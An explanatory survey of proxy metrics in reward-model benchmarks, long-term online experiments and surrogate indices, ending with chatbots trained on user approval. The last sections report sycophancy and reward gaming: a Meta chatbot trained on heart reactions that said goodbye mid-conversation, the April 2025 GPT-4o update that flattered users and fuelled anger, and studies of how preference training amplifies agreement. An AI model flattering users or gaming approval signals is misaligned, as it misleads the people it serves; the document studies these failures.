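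The new benchmark ranked the reward models in much the same order as best-of-16. After GRPO, the benchmark's scores explained more than 60 percent of the variation in the policies' results, which corresponds to a correlation of nearly 0.8. Scores on M-RewardBench, a translation of the original RewardBench into other languages, explained less than 10 percent. The 17 reward models had different base models, and the policy was the same Tulu model that Malik and colleagues used. So a benchmark can predict the result of policy-gradient training across model families, at least if the benchmark resembles the final test.

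Some of the agreement may reflect GPT-4o's preferences, however, because GPT-4o wrote or translated many of the benchmark's prompts, checked its answers, and rated the trained policies on two of the three final tests. A few very poor reward models can also produce a high correlation on their own, as in the PPO experiment with Tulu. But M-RewardBench failed to predict the same ratings of the same policies, so neither problem can fully explain the difference between the two benchmarks.

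The evidence for personal preferences is much more limited. For *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) collected pairs of answers of similar general quality, only one of which meets a particular user's stated needs. They report that their benchmark predicts later results better than other benchmarks, in a comparison covering six reward models and two other sets of personalized preferences.

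| Benchmark | Spearman correlation with best-of-16 | Spearman correlation with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized RewardBench | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| PRISM-Personalized | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Chatbot Arena-Personalized | 0.09 | 0.03 |

With six reward models, a random ranking would reach 0.37 or more about a quarter of the time. Ma and colleagues also report an nDCG above 0.9, but their version of the formula weights first place so heavily that putting the best reward model on top contributes about 0.67 alone. Their margins of error are narrow because each reward model judged roughly 800 to 1,100 pairs per subject. That makes each model's accuracy fairly certain, but there are still only six reward models to rank. OTTO's test had the same weakness.

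Most of the disagreement comes from the smallest InternLM2 reward model. It had the lowest accuracy of the six, about 54 percent on average, but gave the second-best results in both best-of-16 and PPO. Without it, the Spearman correlations would be 0.7 and 0.9. The PPO runs also had no KL penalty and used a policy with only half a billion parameters. Best-of-16 improved on the starting policy with all six reward models, but PPO lowered the average score with two of them. A language model judged all the answers. It nearly always agreed with human raters on the benchmark's own pairs, but each pair has one answer written to satisfy the user's needs and one written to avoid them, which makes the pairs easier to judge than a policy's output.

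### Equally accurate judges with opposite results

Many newer reward models are generative, meaning they write an assessment before naming the better answer. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two of them, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, whose accuracies differed by at most 0.6 percentage points on three benchmarks. The researchers then used each to train the same Qwen3-8B policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of science, coding, instruction following and general conversation, while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse.

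The models did differ in their written assessments. Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro compare each assessment with a reference explanation of why the better answer was better. On one benchmark, RRM-32B gave the wrong reasons for 59 percent of its correct choices, and Qwen3-14B for 40 percent. RRM-32B, for example, praised a bulleted list when the real difference was empathy. Across seven reward models, ordinary accuracy correlated with the policies' average results at only 0.22 to 0.38, depending on the benchmark. A stricter score, which counts a choice only if the reasons are also right, correlated at 0.92 to 0.96.

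The contrast between the two scores depends almost entirely on RRM-32B. In the published results for the other six reward models, ordinary accuracy correlates at about 0.65 to 0.8 with the policies' results, and the stricter score at about 0.8 to 0.9. Ordinary accuracy therefore ranked most of these reward models fairly well, but it did not predict RRM-32B's failure, the one a developer would most want to avoid. The study contains only one such failure, so we don't know whether the stricter score would catch the next one. Gemini 3 Pro also produced the reference explanations, and two of the six reward models had been trained to give reasons that match such references.

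Even within one family of judges, higher accuracy sometimes accompanies worse training results. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained four judges of different sizes to check science answers against a list of criteria for each question, then used each judge to train the same policy with GRPO. The accuracy column below gives a score from 0 to 1 that weights met and unmet criteria equally.

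| Size of judge (parameters) | Accuracy on stored answers | Policy's score after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| 4 billion | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| 8 billion | 0.864 | 0.506 |

All four policies improved on the starting score of 0.232, but the one trained with the most accurate judge improved least. Xie and colleagues suggest that the larger judges gave too many of the policy's answers nearly the maximum score, which left little reward variance to learn from. GPT-4o provided both the labels for the judges and the final scores. In a blind check, members of the research team preferred the policy trained with the 1.7-billion-parameter judge to the untrained one in 72 of 100 cases. They did not compare the four trained policies with each other, so the order in the table depends only on GPT-4o's scores. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in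 *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found a similar reversal in creative writing. Training with the more accurate type of judge produced the worse policy in seven of eight comparisons, though a simulated judge decided which policy was better.

### What a five-point lead is worth

Suppose a developer has two usable reward models, and one scores 5 points higher on RewardBench 2. Among Malik and colleagues' 14 usable reward models, 26 pairs differ by 3 to 7 points. The table shows how often the higher-scoring model in these pairs also gave the better result.

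| Use | All 14 usable reward models | Nine that match the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 | 18 of 26 pairs | 7 of 11 pairs |
| PPO | 4 of 26 pairs | 4 of 11 pairs |

For best-of-n sampling, the reward model with the higher benchmark score is the better choice about two times in three. A 5-point lead on the benchmark brings a small expected gain of about 1 point on the final tests. The developer can check the choice with little compute by generating one set of answers and using each reward model to select from it.

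The only evidence here on DPO comes from Frick and colleagues' nine reward models. When one reward model was 5 points more accurate than another at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, the model trained with it tended to score about 15 Arena points higher, equivalent to winning 52 percent of votes against the model trained with the other. Much of that small advantage comes from one reward model, Athene-RM-70B.

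For PPO, when two reward models both match the policy, a 5-point lead is almost no help in predicting which will train the better policy, and the difference in results is likely to be small. If only one of them matches, the developer should probably choose that one, even if its score is 10 points lower. A very low score is still a good reason to reject a reward model, since all three that scored below 45 did worse in PPO than every matched one that scored above it. Malik and colleagues advise developers to repeat the top-ranked reward model's training recipe starting from their own model, rather than download that reward model.

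How much a 5-point lead means also depends on the benchmark. The same 14 reward models score from 50 to 73 on RewardBench 2, but only from 59.5 to 63.5 on the human votes in Preference Proxy Evaluations. A 5-point lead on those votes would be larger than the gap between the best and worst models.

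## Long experiments: when early online gains did not last

Engineers usually judge offline scores against live tests, but most live tests last two weeks or less. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects what 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities know about the gap between short-term and long-term results. The experts agreed that platforms care most about long-term results but can't run typical tests long enough to see them. A click rate or revenue figure from a live test is therefore also a proxy, and it can mislead for different reasons than an offline score does.

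### A bug that raised Bing's revenue

During an experiment at Microsoft's search engine Bing, a bug gave some users very poor search results. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, report that queries per user rose by over 10 percent and revenue per user by over 30 percent. Two of Bing's main long-term goals were to increase its revenue per search and its share of queries across all search engines. Judged by short-term versions of these goals, the bug looked like a large improvement.

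People who didn't find an answer searched again, and the ads looked more useful next to bad results. To find a better metric, Kohavi and colleagues split the number of queries into three factors:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

A session is a stretch of searching that ends with 30 minutes of inactivity. An experiment's design fixes the number of users in each group, so that number can't be used to compare them. Queries per session should fall when a search engine gets better, because people find answers sooner, but they also fall when people give up. Sessions per user should rise, since satisfied people come back more often. Bing made sessions per user a key part of its criterion for judging experiments.

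Suppose the average user has 10 sessions a month with 2 queries each, for a total of 20 queries. A bug that raises queries per session to 2.2 brings the total to 22, a gain of 10 percent. If frustrated users later cut back to 8 sessions, the total falls to 17.6, 12 percent below the starting point.

Kohavi and colleagues inferred such a decline but did not follow the users affected by the bug. Better evidence comes from an experiment, cited by Sigerson and colleagues, in which Bing deliberately made its results worse. Users first put more effort into the same tasks, then gradually lost confidence and came back less often. Bing still counted revenue, and a textbook chapter by Kohavi, Tang and Xu, *Introduction and Motivation*, describes a criterion that weighs it against sessions per user and several other measures.

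Running a test for longer does not always help. For several of Bing's key metrics, the confidence interval for the percentage change did not narrow as a test went on. Kohavi and colleagues also warn against mistaking a trend in the first few days of a test for a delayed effect. A cumulative average that starts low by chance tends to climb towards the true effect as data come in, which can look like users learning to like a new feature.

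### How Google measured users learning to ignore ads

Showing more ads can raise revenue immediately but teach people to ignore ads later. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) call this ads blindness in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*. They also found the opposite, ads sightedness, where people become more willing to click.

When an A/B test on Google's search ads runs for months, seasons and updates to the rest of the system change the difference between the groups, often by more than user learning does. To isolate user learning, the researchers added a period after the test in which both groups get the same treatment. For example, group A sees the usual number of ads for three months while group B sees more, and then both see the usual number. If group B then clicks less than group A, the cause must be what its members saw earlier.

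This design gives no result until the treatment ends. To track learning during the treatment, Hohnhold and colleagues added a group that sees the extra ads for only one day. Each day, its new members come from a large pool of people who otherwise see the usual number of ads. This group and group B see the same number of ads on any given day, so a difference in their clicks shows how far group B's habits have changed. Google identified people by browser cookies, so the groups consisted of browsers rather than people.

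In ten changes to the ads system, users' willingness to click moved towards a new level along a roughly exponential curve. An invented example shows what this does to a short test. Extra ads raise revenue by 10 percent at first, but users eventually become 12 percent less likely to click, and half of that change takes 30 days:

revenue after t days = 1.10 × [1 − 0.12 × (1 − 2^(−t/30))] × original revenue

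Revenue is still 6 percent above its original level on day 14, when a typical test would be over. The gain disappears after about 61 days, and in the long run revenue is 3 percent below where it started.

*Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) reports that people became more or less willing to click on ads depending on the relevance of the ads they had seen or clicked and the quality of the landing pages. Google used this relationship to predict long-term effects from short-term measures. Each long experiment took about three months and supplied one data point, so the researchers kept the models simple. The models worked for a fairly wide range of changes to the ads, but the effects of changes to the page design were much harder to predict.

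In 2011, Google changed its ad-ranking formula to account for ads' long-term effects on users. Over two years, it also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half, which Hohnhold and colleagues describe as good for both users and the business. Three months may be too short for other services. In an advertising experiment at the music service Pandora, cited by Sigerson and colleagues, some effects after one year were more than double those after two months.

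### From clicks to watch time on YouTube

YouTube changed its search and suggested video rankings to favour videos that increased viewing time. In a September 2012 blog post, YouTube (2012) explained that these features had previously been designed to drive views. This rewarded videos that attracted clicks, including those with misleading or suggestive preview images, whether or not people kept watching.

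One video can get many more clicks than another but much less viewing time. Suppose 100 people see the preview for each of two videos. Ten click on video A and leave after 20 seconds, while four click on video B and watch for 6 minutes. A gets 2.5 times as many clicks, but B gets 24 minutes of viewing compared with a little over 3 for A.

YouTube began ranking suggested videos by watch time in March 2012 and search results in October (The Next Web, *YouTube Search now ranks videos according to time spent watching*, 2012). It described its experiments with the new search ranking as "less clicking, more watching". A live test judged only on clicks would have led YouTube to reject the change. Business Insider later reported that, by YouTube's account, watch time had grown by 50 percent a year since 2012. There was no control group for that growth, and more phones, videos and users would have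 raised watch time under either ranking.

Short-term watch time also turned out to be a poor guide to long-term watch time. Sigerson and colleagues cite an experiment in which YouTube ranked "trashy" or "tabloid-style" videos lower. Watch time was down by 0.5 percent after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in a comparison group without the change. Replacing clicks with watch time fixed the problem of videos that people abandon within seconds, but not the problem of videos that they watch to the end and later tire of.

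### What Twitter users said they wanted

Even a lasting rise in use may not mean that people like what they see. In internal experiments at Twitter, people had spent more time on the platform when it ranked tweets by predicted engagement, such as replies and retweets, than when it showed the newest first. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) asked users about the tweets themselves.

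The researchers recruited 806 people in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking chose for each person, and the researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order. The table shows how the engagement ranking differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations.

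| Rating by the participant | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side | | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The engagement ranking clearly increased time on the platform, but by users' stated preferences it was only slightly better overall, and it was worse for political tweets. Its tweets left readers angrier, sadder and more anxious, but also a little happier, so it seems to have favoured emotional tweets in general.

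Milli and colleagues also built a third timeline from the ten tweets each person most wanted to see out of their roughly 20. It contained less anger and less partisan content, mainly because it left out tweets from the other political side. It had less hostility towards the reader's own side but about as much towards the other side. Stated preferences are therefore also a flawed proxy, at least when people choose from only 20 tweets, half of which an engagement ranking had picked.

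The study is a snapshot of what people saw, so it can't show whether the engagement ranking made anyone leave Twitter or change their political views. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The study's main contribution is to separate whether engagement lasts from whether people want to see what they are shown. A longer test would not separate these, because time on the platform could stay high for years even if people preferred not to see the political tweets that keep them there.

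### How often early results reverse

The table lists long experiments cited by Sigerson and colleagues in which the early and later results differed.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook turned off some quality signals, mainly against clickbait and pages full of ads | Impressions up about 0.4% after one month | Less activity after two years |
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Less time spent | More time spent after a year |
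| YouTube ranked tabloid-style videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time up after three months |
| Pinterest added a badge to draw people back | Daily active users up 7% | Daily active users up 2.5% |

The first three reversed, and all three concern content quality or relevance. The experts named two other areas where reversals are more likely. Games can push players to spend more and then lose them, and travel sites can misread price tests because people book different numbers of days ahead.

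Outside these areas, most of the experts considered reversals rare and thought that published work overstates how common they are because they make interesting stories. Microsoft researchers found no experiment in which a significant effect in one direction became a significant effect in the other, but few tests run long enough and have enough users to detect both effects. Sigerson and colleagues say that systematic public evidence is scarce, so the consensus rests largely on the experience of people who run short tests. Effects change in size more often than in sign, especially for measures of retention. On social media, a change in ranking can take about a month to reach half of its long-term effect on daily active users.

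### Predicting the long term from several early measures

If a single early measure is unreliable, several may do better together. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, set out a method for combining them, called the surrogate index. It needs two sets of data. One is an experiment with short-term results only, and the other is a set of past records with both short-term and long-term results. In the simplest, linear version, an engineer takes three steps:

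1. Use the past records to fit a regression that predicts the long-term outcome from the short-term measures.
2. Use the experiment to estimate how much the new version changes each short-term measure.
3. Multiply each change by its regression weight and add up the results.

The answer is correct under three conditions. The experiment must assign users at random or in another way that allows a fair comparison. The relation between short-term and long-term results must be the same in the past records as in the experiment, which Athey and colleagues call comparability. The third condition, surrogacy, is the hardest to meet. Among people with the same short-term results and background, those who got the new version must have the same long-term results as those who got the old one, so the change can affect the long-term outcome only through the short-term measures.

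In an invented example, a video service wants to predict how often users will visit in their sixth month from their clicks and viewing hours in the first week. Each extra click causes 0.2 more visits, and each extra hour causes 0.5 more. A new ranker adds 2 clicks and 0.4 hours per user, partly by promoting videos with exaggerated titles, which slowly erode users' trust.

| Path | Change in week one | Visits per unit | Effect on visits in month six |
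|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | +2 | 0.2 | +0.4 |
| Viewing hours | +0.4 | 0.5 | +0.2 |
| Trust in the recommendations | not measured | | −0.9 |
| **Total** | | | **−0.3** |

The surrogate index leaves out the third path and predicts a gain of 0.6 visits, while the true effect is a loss of 0.3. After six months, the service could find the mistake by comparing people with equal clicks and hours, since those with the new ranker would make 0.9 fewer visits, but it wants a prediction because it can't wait that long. Athey and colleagues show that the experiment and the past records alone can't test the conditions.

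Adding more short-term measures can help. In one of their examples, past records come from informative ads, where people who click often buy. A new clickbait ad gets many clicks from people with no interest in the product, so an index based only on clicks predicts too many sales. Adding time spent on the seller's website to the index reduces the error, because people tricked into clicking leave quickly.

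### Why active users make early measures look better than they are

The index can fail even if the short-term measures capture every path. Chen (2026), in *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?*, gives an example that fits a video service well. Let U be a person's free time and T be 1 for the new ranker and 0 for the old one:

viewing this week: S = T + U

viewing in six months: Y = S + U

The new ranker raises S by 1, which raises Y by 1, and has no other effect on Y. In the past records, everyone had the old ranker, so T = 0, S = U and Y = 2S. A regression on these records gives S a weight of 2, so the index predicts that the new ranker will raise Y by 2, twice the true effect. The weight is too large because it also includes the direct effect of free time, which raises viewing both now and later.

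*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes the worst outcome, the surrogate paradox, in which a change increases short-term engagement but reduces retention. This possibility makes it risky to choose surrogates from usage logs. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* reports that people whose sessions lasted more than 5 minutes came back about 2.2 hours sooner than people with shorter sessions. Longer sessions may bring people back, or people with more free time may both stay longer and return sooner. The paper also reports that saves and in-depth exploration of related items were associated with later retention, while heavy shallow browsing was often misleading after adjusting for how much people had been shown.

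Companies can avoid this problem by learning the weights from past experiments instead of from usage logs. They look at how changes in the short-term measure relate to changes in the long-term one across many experiments. Sigerson and colleagues prefer this approach but warn that the two measures can appear linked even if none of the experiments had any real effect. A test group that happens to contain keener users will show higher activity in both the short term and the long term. One remedy is to split each experiment's users at random into two halves and compare the short-term change in one half with the long-term change in the other, because chance differences in one half are unrelated to those in the other.

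The approach also needs at least as many long experiments as there are short-term measures in the index, and few platforms have enough. Netflix did, and built a new proxy metric from past experiments. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how Netflix then used 123 past A/B tests to estimate what it would have gained by basing launch decisions on the new metric instead of the old one. Netflix picked tests that resembled those it planned to run, such as improvements to recommendations. The new metric did better, and Netflix adopted it on its experimentation platform.

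### Two hundred tests at Netflix

The largest published check of a surrogate index also comes from Netflix. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used 200 tests of personalization algorithms, with 1,098 new versions, to check whether 14 days of data would have led to the same decisions as 63 days. The outcome was a daily average for each member, and their index used only its early values to predict the average over all 63 days.

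Launch decisions based on the 14-day index matched those based on the 63-day result about 95 percent of the time. Of the versions that qualified for launch on the index, 79 percent also qualified on the 63-day result, and none turned out to be significantly harmful. The index identified 65 percent of the versions that qualified on the 63-day result.

The 95 percent figure makes the index look better than it is, because most versions made no clear difference. The three percentages are consistent with about 10 percent of the versions being worth launching. In that case, a rule of never launching anything would agree with the long test about 90 percent of the time. Out of 1,000 versions, a team following the index would launch 65 of the 100 good ones, miss the other 35, and launch 17 that weren't worth launching.

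Shorter tests may still be worthwhile even if they miss a third of the good versions. A company that cuts its tests from two months to two weeks could run up to four times as many. With four times as many tests and 65 percent recall, it would find 2.6 times as many good versions, if the extra ideas were as good as the first ones. Zhang and colleagues calculate that running about 53 percent more tests would be enough to find as many good versions as before.

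The test was also fairly easy. The first 14 days make up 22 percent of the 63-day average, so a lucky start raises both the prediction and the result. Sixty-three days is a short time for a subscription service. The study provides good evidence that two weeks can stand in for two months when Netflix adjusts its recommendations, but much less evidence about retention over years or about changes unlike those in the 200 tests.

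The experts whom Sigerson and colleagues consulted also found it hard to beat a simple measure, the short-term version of the long-term metric (for example, visits this week as a predictor of visits in six months). The short-term version works badly for rare events like travel bookings, for new products and for revenue that comes at the expense of user engagement.

### Errors too small to notice

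A surrogate index usually gives a more precise estimate than the long-term outcome itself, because it removes much of the random variation between people. If surrogacy fails, the estimate is wrong but its confidence interval is still narrow. Chen tested this on an email marketing experiment with 64,000 customers, using early signals to predict purchases. The index's estimate was off by about 25 percent, and its 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true effect only 7 percent of the time. A statistical check for such failures detected one in only 11 percent of random splits of the data.

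In an experiment with 14 million users from Criteo, the check did detect the same kind of failure. In Chen's simulations, however, more data did not remove the problem. With ten times as many users, the check could detect smaller violations, but the confidence intervals also narrowed around the wrong value, so smaller violations became harmful.

If users join an experiment over several weeks, the long-term outcomes of the first to join are known before the rest. Chen recommends using them to correct the prediction:

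corrected effect = measured effect on early users + λ × (predicted effect on all users − predicted effect on early users)

The weight λ is larger when the predictions are more informative. In the video example, suppose the index predicts a gain of 0.6 visits for all users and 0.5 for the early users, but the early users show a loss of 0.3. With λ = 1, the corrected estimate is −0.3 + (0.6 − 0.5) = −0.2, which has the right sign. The correction assumes that early users resemble later ones, and it needs enough early users. In samples of 30,000 Criteo users, where purchases were rare, its 95 percent intervals contained the true effect only 85 percent of the time.

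### When a short test is enough

Short tests and surrogates have worked best when the new change resembles past ones, the outcome falls within a period that earlier tests covered, and users don't change their habits in response. Netflix's 200 tests met the first two conditions by design. Google's users did change their habits in response to ads, so a two-week test of ad load would have been misleading no matter how many people took part.

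Similarity depends on both how a change works and which metric it moves. Sigerson and colleagues give the example of a platform where activity on day 7 has predicted activity on day 60. A team could raise day-7 activity by sending everyone a notification that day. The surrogate would improve, but the reason it used to predict day-60 activity would no longer hold. The experts therefore doubted that an index learned from notification tests would work for ranking tests, or even for notification tests a few years later.

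Past experiments also leave out many of the cases where a surrogate could do the most damage. Teams usually stop a test early if the effect is very large, and they are especially quick to stop one that looks bad. Most long experiments therefore test changes that had moderate effects and looked promising at the start. A surrogate that does well on these may do badly on a change with a large effect.

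The recommender can also learn from an experiment. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a short-video platform that wanted people to go to bed earlier. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it raised the ranking scores of videos in which celebrities told viewers to get some rest. During the campaign week, late-night use rose by 14.75 percent and total use by 2.18 percent, and use stayed higher for several weeks after the campaign ended.

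Luo, Yao and Zhang propose that the recommender had been showing some people too little celebrity content to detect that they liked it, and that data from the campaign led it to show them more. Changes in what people were shown afterwards support this explanation, but the experiment provides stronger evidence for the rise in use. If the explanation is right, Google's method of treating both groups alike after a test would not isolate user learning on a personalized feed, because the recommender would still show the groups different content.

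## Chatbots trained on the approval of their users

Companies that run chatbots collect much the same signals as recommender platforms, including thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, emoji reactions, the length of conversations and whether people come back. They can use these signals to compare two models in an A/B test and as a reward for training the next model. A chatbot trained on them is exposed to both the optimization gap and the horizon gap, because a reply can win approval today without helping the person later. The best-known result is sycophancy, where a model flatters users or agrees with them even when they are wrong.

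### Longer conversations and return visits on Chai

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) shows that two engagement signals can lead to different choices. The experiment used Chai, an app where people chat with characters designed as friends, mentors or fictional figures. Its language model was GPT-J, which is small and weak by today's standards. Reward models chose each reply from four candidates (best-of-4 sampling).

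The reward models learned from what users had done after earlier replies. One predicted whether the user would continue the conversation, another whether the user would accept the reply without asking for a new one, and a third whether both would happen. Irvine and colleagues gave the chatbot with each reward model to a separate group of new users for 30 days and compared it with the chatbot without one.

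| What the reward model predicts | Change in conversation length | Change in retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| User continues the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User accepts the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward model that increased conversation length the most produced the smallest gain in retention. The difference between retention gains of 12.1 and 30.3 percent is unlikely to be chance, since the margins of error are about 4.5 points. Chai's usual procedure would have missed this, because Irvine and colleagues normally tested retention only if a reward model beat the previous best on conversation length. Bing had a similar problem with queries per session, which rose when its search results got worse.

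Users' star ratings were a weaker training signal than their behaviour. Of the replies that users rated, 84 percent received the maximum of four stars, and a reward model trained to predict four-star ratings had no clear effect on conversation length. A model trained to predict ratings of three or more stars lengthened conversations by about 10 percent. Irvine and colleagues suggest that avoiding bad replies matters more than finding the best ones.

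The experiment had a control group and real users, so it is good evidence that the reward models made people return more often. It doesn't show that returning was good for them. Milli and colleagues' Twitter results are a reason to distinguish the two, since people spent more time with a ranking they liked only slightly better overall.

### Heart reactions at Meta

Users of Meta's chatbot leave a heart on about 1 reply in 1,000. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million replies to predict these hearts. They then checked it much as recommender engineers check an offline metric. They had ten earlier versions of the chatbot answer the same 10,000 prompts, and compared the reward model's average score for each version with the share of that version's replies that received hearts in live tests. The correlation was 0.95,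 higher than in most of the matched recommender studies.

Han and colleagues had not trained any of those ten versions directly on hearts. They next trained three copies of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with rewards for helpfulness and safety, and also rewarded two of them for predicted hearts. They tested all three on live users, with at least a million prompts per copy.

| Weight of the heart reward | Hearts from live users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
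|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart when a conversation ends warmly, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. The copy with the largest heart reward sometimes said goodbye in reply after reply while the user was still writing. Both copies trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions, and their safety scores fell. The 16 percent drop in helpfulness was measured by another reward model, so it may not match what users experienced.

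Predicted and actual hearts both rose, so the heart predictor did not fail the way proxies do in experiments with a simulated judge, where true reward eventually falls. A developer who looked only at hearts would have concluded that the offline test, the training and the live test had all worked. But hearts measure only part of what makes a reply good, mainly its tone.

Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they seemed to predict retention. New users who left hearts on a 10-percentage-point larger share of replies on the first day had 8 percent higher odds of being active in the second week. The analysis adjusted for first-day usage, but it has the same weakness as surrogates chosen from usage logs, since people who already like a chatbot may both leave hearts and return. Han and colleagues report that retention is harder to predict from individual replies and leave training for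 it to future work.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Late on Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

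OpenAI published a short explanation within days, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and a longer one on May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company trains ChatGPT's models with several reward signals at once, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It also changed the use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested on its own.

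The combined model also generally looked good in offline evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers found that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the release process had no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI launched the model despite the testers' concerns because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

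*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation reprinted by Khaleej Times, cites four employees who said that test users preferred the new version's responses and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found that the model prolonged conversations and validated users too much. The Decoder's summary of the investigation reports that daily and weekly return rates had become key measures of success for ChatGPT.

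The accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees say the tone team set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. Both accounts can be true if the discussion never made it into the formal test results.

The offline and live results agreed, so the usual offline-online gap does not explain this failure. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks were both a training reward and one of the measures in the A/B tests. If a model learns to win approval by flattery, a test that counts approval will record an improvement. Only the testers' evidence depended on neither users' approval nor a fixed set of evaluations.

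OpenAI knows directly what it changed, how the tests turned out and when it withdrew the update. Restoring the old version gives good evidence that the update as a whole caused the change in behaviour, but it is much less certain which part was responsible. In its first explanation, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In its second, it gave an "early assessment" that several changes may have combined to cause the problem. OpenAI believes these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the effect. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it does so broadly.

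An invented example shows how a new reward could weaken an old one. Suppose the main reward gives a frank answer 0.7 and a flattering answer 0.6, while the thumbs reward gives them 0.5 and 0.9. The frank answer has the higher total when the thumbs reward has less than 20 percent of the weight. At 30 percent, the flattering answer scores 0.69 and the frank answer 0.64. This explanation is plausible, but neither account reports testing it by training the same update without the thumbs reward and comparing the two models.

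After the rollback, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It committed to blocking a launch over problems with a model's behaviour, even when A/B tests look good, and to giving hands-on testing more weight. It also planned to release some updates first to volunteers who would give feedback. In its first explanation, OpenAI had promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight when it uses feedback. It did not explain how it would measure this, and any early measure would have to meet the same surrogacy condition as one used for a recommender system.

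### Where sycophancy comes from

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) states when training on preferences makes a model more sycophantic. It considers prompts in which the user holds a false belief, so that each answer either agrees with the belief or corrects it. If training is gentle, agreement becomes more common when agreeing answers have a higher average reward than corrections. Under stronger training, a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can make agreement more common even if corrections have the higher average.

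For example, suppose a model agrees with a false belief in 30 percent of its answers, and every agreeing answer scores 1 point more than every correction. The best policy with a KL penalty of β = 1 agrees 54 percent of the time, and with β = 0.5 it agrees 76 percent of the time. If corrections scored 1 point more instead, agreement would fall to 14 percent at β = 1. The result also depends on the starting model, since one that agreed only 1 percent of the time would reach only 2.7 percent with the original reward and β = 1.

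Whether a reward model scores agreement above correction depends on its raters, both on how strong their preferences are and on how often they prefer agreement. Suppose that in nine pairs out of ten, 55 percent of raters prefer the agreeing answer, and in the tenth, 99 percent prefer the correction. The average log-odds of choosing agreement are then −0.28, so a Bradley-Terry reward model that fits these preferences gives corrections the higher average score. Pairwise accuracy would miss this because it counts only which answer usually wins.

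Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on prompts that included a user's mistaken belief. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts, and the correcting answers scored higher on the rest. As n grew, best-of-n sampling made sycophancy more common on the first group of prompts and less common on the second. The overall effect of training therefore depends on the mix of prompts.

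They also suggest that the problem is worse when people rate answers to their own prompts, because raters who share the mistaken belief will tend to prefer an answer that confirms it. They have not tested this, but it would matter for thumbs-up data, where the rater is normally the person who asked.

Studies of open models show that sycophancy can appear before any preference training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) applied three sycophancy tests to three model families at each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, each model's sycophancy score was already at least 92 percent of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The largest later increase, 11.7 points on a test of agreement with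 users' opinions, came from a stage that rewards answers a program can check.

This is good evidence that preference training does not cause all sycophancy, but it is weaker evidence about thumbs-up rewards. The three models had between 3 and 8 billion parameters and learned from stored preference pairs, whereas a company can keep collecting feedback on its latest model. Much of the fine-tuning data also came from larger models that had been through preference training, so some of the sycophancy could have come from them. In all three model families, an internal pattern associated with sycophancy was stronger for the preferred answers in the training pairs than for the rejected ones, even though the models often did not become more sycophantic in their behaviour.

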